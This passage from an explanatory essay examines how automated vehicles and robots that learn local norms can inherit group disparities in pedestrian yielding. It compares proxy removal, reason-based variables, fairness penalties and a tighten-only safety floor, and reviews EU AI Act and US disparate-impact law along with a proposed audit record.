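A model can often infer a deleted variable from its other inputs. Suppose the developer drops the area label, but the model can still identify the area from the camera image 90 percent of the time. It then predicts a yielding rate of 53 percent for scenes that look like the first area and 77 percent for the others. The gap between the groups falls only from 18 to 11.5 points. Weaker recognition does much less harm. If the model identified the area only 70 percent of the time, the gap would be 2.9 points.

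Street scenes contain demographic information. Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, cites a 2017 study by Gebru and colleagues that used street-level images to estimate the demographic makeup of neighborhoods. According to *Modeling Urban Food Insecurity with Google Street View Images* (2025), that model relied mainly on the cars in view. Blurring faces would not remove such clues. The benchmark *CityLens* (2025), which tests whether models can infer an area's social and economic indicators in 17 cities, uses images from platforms that already blur faces and license plates.

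Tan's own experiments suggest that images alone can be a weak source of information about an area. Three small vision-language models estimated the population of 150 areas from ten street views and one satellite image per area, without the city's name. Their average errors were 2.03 to 2.65 on a scale from 0 to 9.9 that ranks areas by percentile. Always guessing the middle would give an error of about 2.5 if the areas were spread evenly over that scale. The median of the five nearest areas was a better estimate than any of the models produced. Statistics from neighboring areas also predicted house prices as well as or better than the images did.

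A norm model's map data may therefore reveal more about an area than its camera images do. If the developer deletes the neighborhood's name but leaves the coordinates, the model can learn the same information from nearby recordings. But population and house prices are not protected attributes, and Tan tested general-purpose models without training them for the task. A model trained on thousands of local scenes could recognize an area much better.

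The developer can check for this by trying to predict the area or the group from the model's embeddings, as in the earlier tests for proxies. The developer can also train the model until a second network can no longer recover the area. But road width and parked cars help identify an area and also affect whether a driver can stop, so removing all trace of the area may remove useful safety information.

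### Replacing location with reasons

A better substitute for location is the set of facts that make it relevant, such as the speed limit, sight lines and school hours. Poor sight lines leave drivers less time to react, and during school hours the people crossing are more likely to be children. A model that has these facts can treat similar streets alike wherever they are.

In the example, a model given only the speed limit yields 87.5 percent of the time on 25 mph streets and 42.5 percent of the time on 40 mph streets. It treats pedestrians the same on streets with the same speed limit, but the overall gap is still 13.5 points because members of G cross 40 mph streets more often.

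Part of that gap is an error. The model estimates that the higher speed limit lowers yielding by 45 points, but the difference within each area is only 40. Most crossings on fast streets are in the first area, where drivers yield less on both kinds of street, so the estimated effect of the speed limit includes some of the area's effect. To prevent this, the developer can include the area during training, then average the predictions over both areas when the vehicle drives. The predicted rates become 85 percent on slower streets and 45 percent on fast ones, and the gap falls to 12 points. A developer may therefore need to record a suspected proxy to stop other variables from replacing it.

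The objection to using reasons is that someone has to decide which ones count. A developer could keep adding variables until they explain the whole gap, and some might just be better demographic proxies. It is safer to choose the variables before looking at the gap and to require a safety reason for each one. The list may still be incomplete, since few maps record whether a hedge hides a waiting pedestrian.

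### Penalizing differences between groups

Instead of removing a variable, the developer can penalize the model for assigning different costs to groups:

minimize L(c) + μ ( E[c(s, a, z) | G] − E[c(s, a, z) | others] )²

Here L(c) measures how poorly the cost function explains the demonstrations, and a is the act of driving on past a waiting pedestrian. Each E is an average over the waiting pedestrians in one group, and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

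In the logit choice model, the cost of driving on is 0 in the first area, where half of drivers yield, and 1.39 in the second. The average cost is 0.28 for members of G and 1.11 for others, so the model treats driving past a member of G as a much smaller violation. As μ grows, the costs in the two areas converge, and if area is the model's only input, both end at 0.62, which gives a yielding rate of 65 percent. The result is the same as dropping location, except that the developer has also had to collect group data.

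The penalty is more useful when the model has many inputs, because it acts on the outcome whichever variable produces the difference. It could therefore reduce a gap caused by unnoticed clues in the images. Census figures may be enough if the developer knows each area's composition, but they would mislead the model if members of G used different streets from their neighbors.

A more serious weakness is that the formula is symmetric. The model can reduce the squared difference equally well by protecting G more or by protecting everyone else less. A developer who wants only the first has to specify that separately.

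### Letting context tighten a safety cost but never loosen it

The tighten-only rule does this by setting a baseline cost, c₀, for each act in each state:

c(s, a, z) ≥ c₀(s, a) for every context z

One way to implement it is to learn a cost ĉ from local demonstrations and use whichever is higher:

c(s, a, z) = max( c₀(s, a), ĉ(s, a, z) )

If c₀ for driving on is set to the second area's standard of 1.39, the rule raises the first area's cost from 0 to 1.39 and leaves the second area's unchanged. The vehicle then yields 80 percent of the time in both areas. No pedestrian is worse off than with local drivers, and the rule needs no data about anyone's group.

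The tighten-only rule resembles the "minimum rate constraints" that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose for levelling up, which enforce minimum acceptable thresholds of harm, but it sets the minimum for each context. The rule also limits the damage from sparse data, because a poor local estimate can make the vehicle too strict but never more lenient than the baseline.

A floor does not guarantee equality. If c₀ corresponds to yielding 65 percent of the time, the first area's rate is 65 percent, the second's stays at 80, and a gap of 9 points remains. The baseline can also vary with the state, which includes the vehicle's speed. If the developer adopts the second area's standard for each kind of street, 90 percent on slow streets and 50 percent on fast ones, the first area's overall rate rises only to 60 percent. A single 80 percent standard would remove the gap, but it might require the vehicle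 to brake dangerously hard on fast roads. Braking therefore needs its own safety cost, which has to be tested together with the yielding standard.

The rule should apply to the robot's own acts, not to those of the people it monitors. If context could freely tighten the norm against noise, the security robot in the earlier example would intervene more often in the area that officers patrolled more. If the rule instead applied to the robot's act of intervening, context could make the robot more reluctant to confront people, but never less reluctant than the baseline.

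#### Who sets the baseline

Traffic law is a natural source for c₀ where it covers the act. Otherwise, the developer could use the strictest local custom, ask people what they expect or let a regulator decide.

Using the strictest local custom as the baseline is easy but unreliable. Suppose drivers in 20 areas all yield 65 percent of the time, and the developer has recorded 25 drivers in each. By chance, the highest of the 20 recorded rates will be about 83 percent on average. The baseline would then be stricter than the actual custom in any area, and adding more areas would raise it further. Partial pooling reduces this error.

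A public body has the strongest claim to set the baseline for driving, because pedestrians bear the risk without being the company's customers. That body should also ask people in areas with poor driving what they think drivers ought to do. Otherwise c₀ may impose the customs of the most influential neighborhood.

#### What a strict baseline loses

The rule makes a machine behave badly where looser norms are harmless. If c₀ for loud talk were set to the library's value of 3.89, a robot would talk loudly on 2 percent of its visits to parties, while 90 percent of the guests do.

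Strictness can also burden a group. If the baseline for noise came from a quiet suburb, a robot would treat ordinary celebrations elsewhere as violations. The rule therefore suits norms about physical danger and other serious harm. Etiquette norms should be free to become stricter or looser, subject to the checks for proxies.

### European law

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires data sets for high-risk systems to account for the particular geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This is especially important where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they would if the security robot's reports became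 training data.

These requirements do not apply yet. They take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that listed systems on the market before the 2027 date are generally covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterward.

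*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, which postponed these dates, also moved the permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or religion, only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. Providers and deployers of other AI systems may now process such data under the same conditions, but paragraph 2, which covers them, does not require them to look for bias.

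Automated vehicles fall mostly outside these provisions. Mishcon de Reya's copy of Annex I lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws, which are in Section B. Only a few articles of the amended Act apply to high-risk AI in products under that section, and neither Article 10 nor Article 4a is among them. The Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain vehicle rules, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. A carmaker therefore probably can't rely on Article 4a when it collects data on pedestrians' ethnicity. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments also moved machinery to Section B, which could affect many robots.

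### United States law

In the United States, the legal dispute is over whether anyone should be liable for the disparate impact of a neutral practice. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it federal policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it.

Several agencies then changed their rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination by recipients of federal money. The Justice Department's change took effect on December 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and the U.S. Department of Education made a similar one. The Transportation Department's change, which is the most relevant to vehicles, took effect on June 11, 2026. *Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations* (Federal Register, 2026) states that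 the department will now act only on intentional discrimination.

Suppose a city uses federal transportation money to run automated shuttles that produce the 18-point gap. Before June 2026, the department could have treated the gap as a possible violation even if nobody intended it. Private plaintiffs had been unable to sue under such disparate-impact rules since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*.

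An executive order can't repeal a statute. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and that housing and credit law also recognize it. State laws also remain in effect, although the order directs the attorney general to look for grounds to override them. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a lawsuit that two organizations filed on October 29, 2026 to challenge the weakening of federal credit rules.

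Measuring outcomes still helps show whether discrimination is intentional. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* takes the Justice Department's rule as a sign that the government will try to infer intent from racial differences in outcomes. Pillsbury notes that the attorney general's July 2025 guidance recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. A city that knows about the gap and can explain its use of the speed limit would probably be in a stronger position than one that never checked.

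The choice of remedy may carry legal risk as well. The Transportation Department also removed provisions that allowed, and sometimes required, recipients to consider race to overcome unintended effects. A training penalty that uses pedestrians' race could face a legal challenge for doing so, while a safety floor uses no racial data.

### Fitting the setting without copying discrimination

The European duty to fit the setting can conflict with the duty not to discriminate. A developer who records drivers in the first area has data that reflects that area accurately, including that half of them don't yield. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* states that the law should presume that a system trained and tested on data from its setting complies with the relevant data-governance measure, which gives the developer an incentive to do no more than that. But the gap between the groups grows as the model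 reproduces local driving more faithfully.

The conflict is smaller than it seems, because Article 10 governs the data and does not require the system to imitate everything in it. The presumption covers only the requirement that the data fit the setting, so the developer must still examine the data for bias. The vehicle can still use the recordings to predict others' behavior, while a safety floor governs its own driving.

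A conflict remains where fitting the setting means treating people differently for a reason that others reject. The speed limit is the clearest case in the example. If a city rejects a high speed limit as a reason for yielding less, the vehicle has to drive more slowly on the fast roads in the first area, which may surprise the drivers behind it. The city could also lower the speed limit, which would help pedestrians whether or not the approaching car is automated.

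### An audit record for a context variable

An audit record should let someone outside the development team see what a context variable changes, why the model uses it and who could be worse off because of it. Article 10 provides several of the headings, including the origin of the data, the assumptions about what it measures, the examination for bias and any gaps. As of October 2026, the only published European standard supporting the high-risk rules covers quality management, so developers must still work out much of the format themselves. The table shows a possible record for the area label in the invented example.

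| Entry | Area label |
|---|---|
| Definition | two areas, with a dated map of the boundary |
| Purpose | predict whether other drivers will yield |
| Data | who recorded the drivers, when, for what original purpose, and how many in each area and on each kind of street |
| Assumption | recordings show what drivers do, not what residents think they should do |
| Effect | changing only the label changes yielding by 10 points on either kind of street |
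| Link to the group | the label predicts membership of G correctly 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing |
| Outcomes | G gets 56% yielding and others 74%, with separate figures for each speed limit |
| Accepted reasons | speed limit, with the name of the body that accepted it and any objections |
| Safety baseline | yield at least 80% of the time, with the person or body that set it and the results of braking tests |
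| Alternatives | results without the label, with coarser zones and with the speed limit alone |
| Group data | why the audit needed it, who had access and when the developer will delete it |
| Gaps | no recordings at night, and no measurements of sight lines |
| Decision | use the label to predict other drivers, but not to lower the vehicle's own standard |
| Review | a named person, a date, and events that require an earlier check, such as a new speed limit |

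The record should include the results for rejected alternatives, because an auditor can't judge the downside of using a variable without knowing how well the model works when it is absent. It should also include old versions, so that if the company later moves the boundary or lowers the baseline, an auditor can compare the vehicle's treatment of each group before and after the change.
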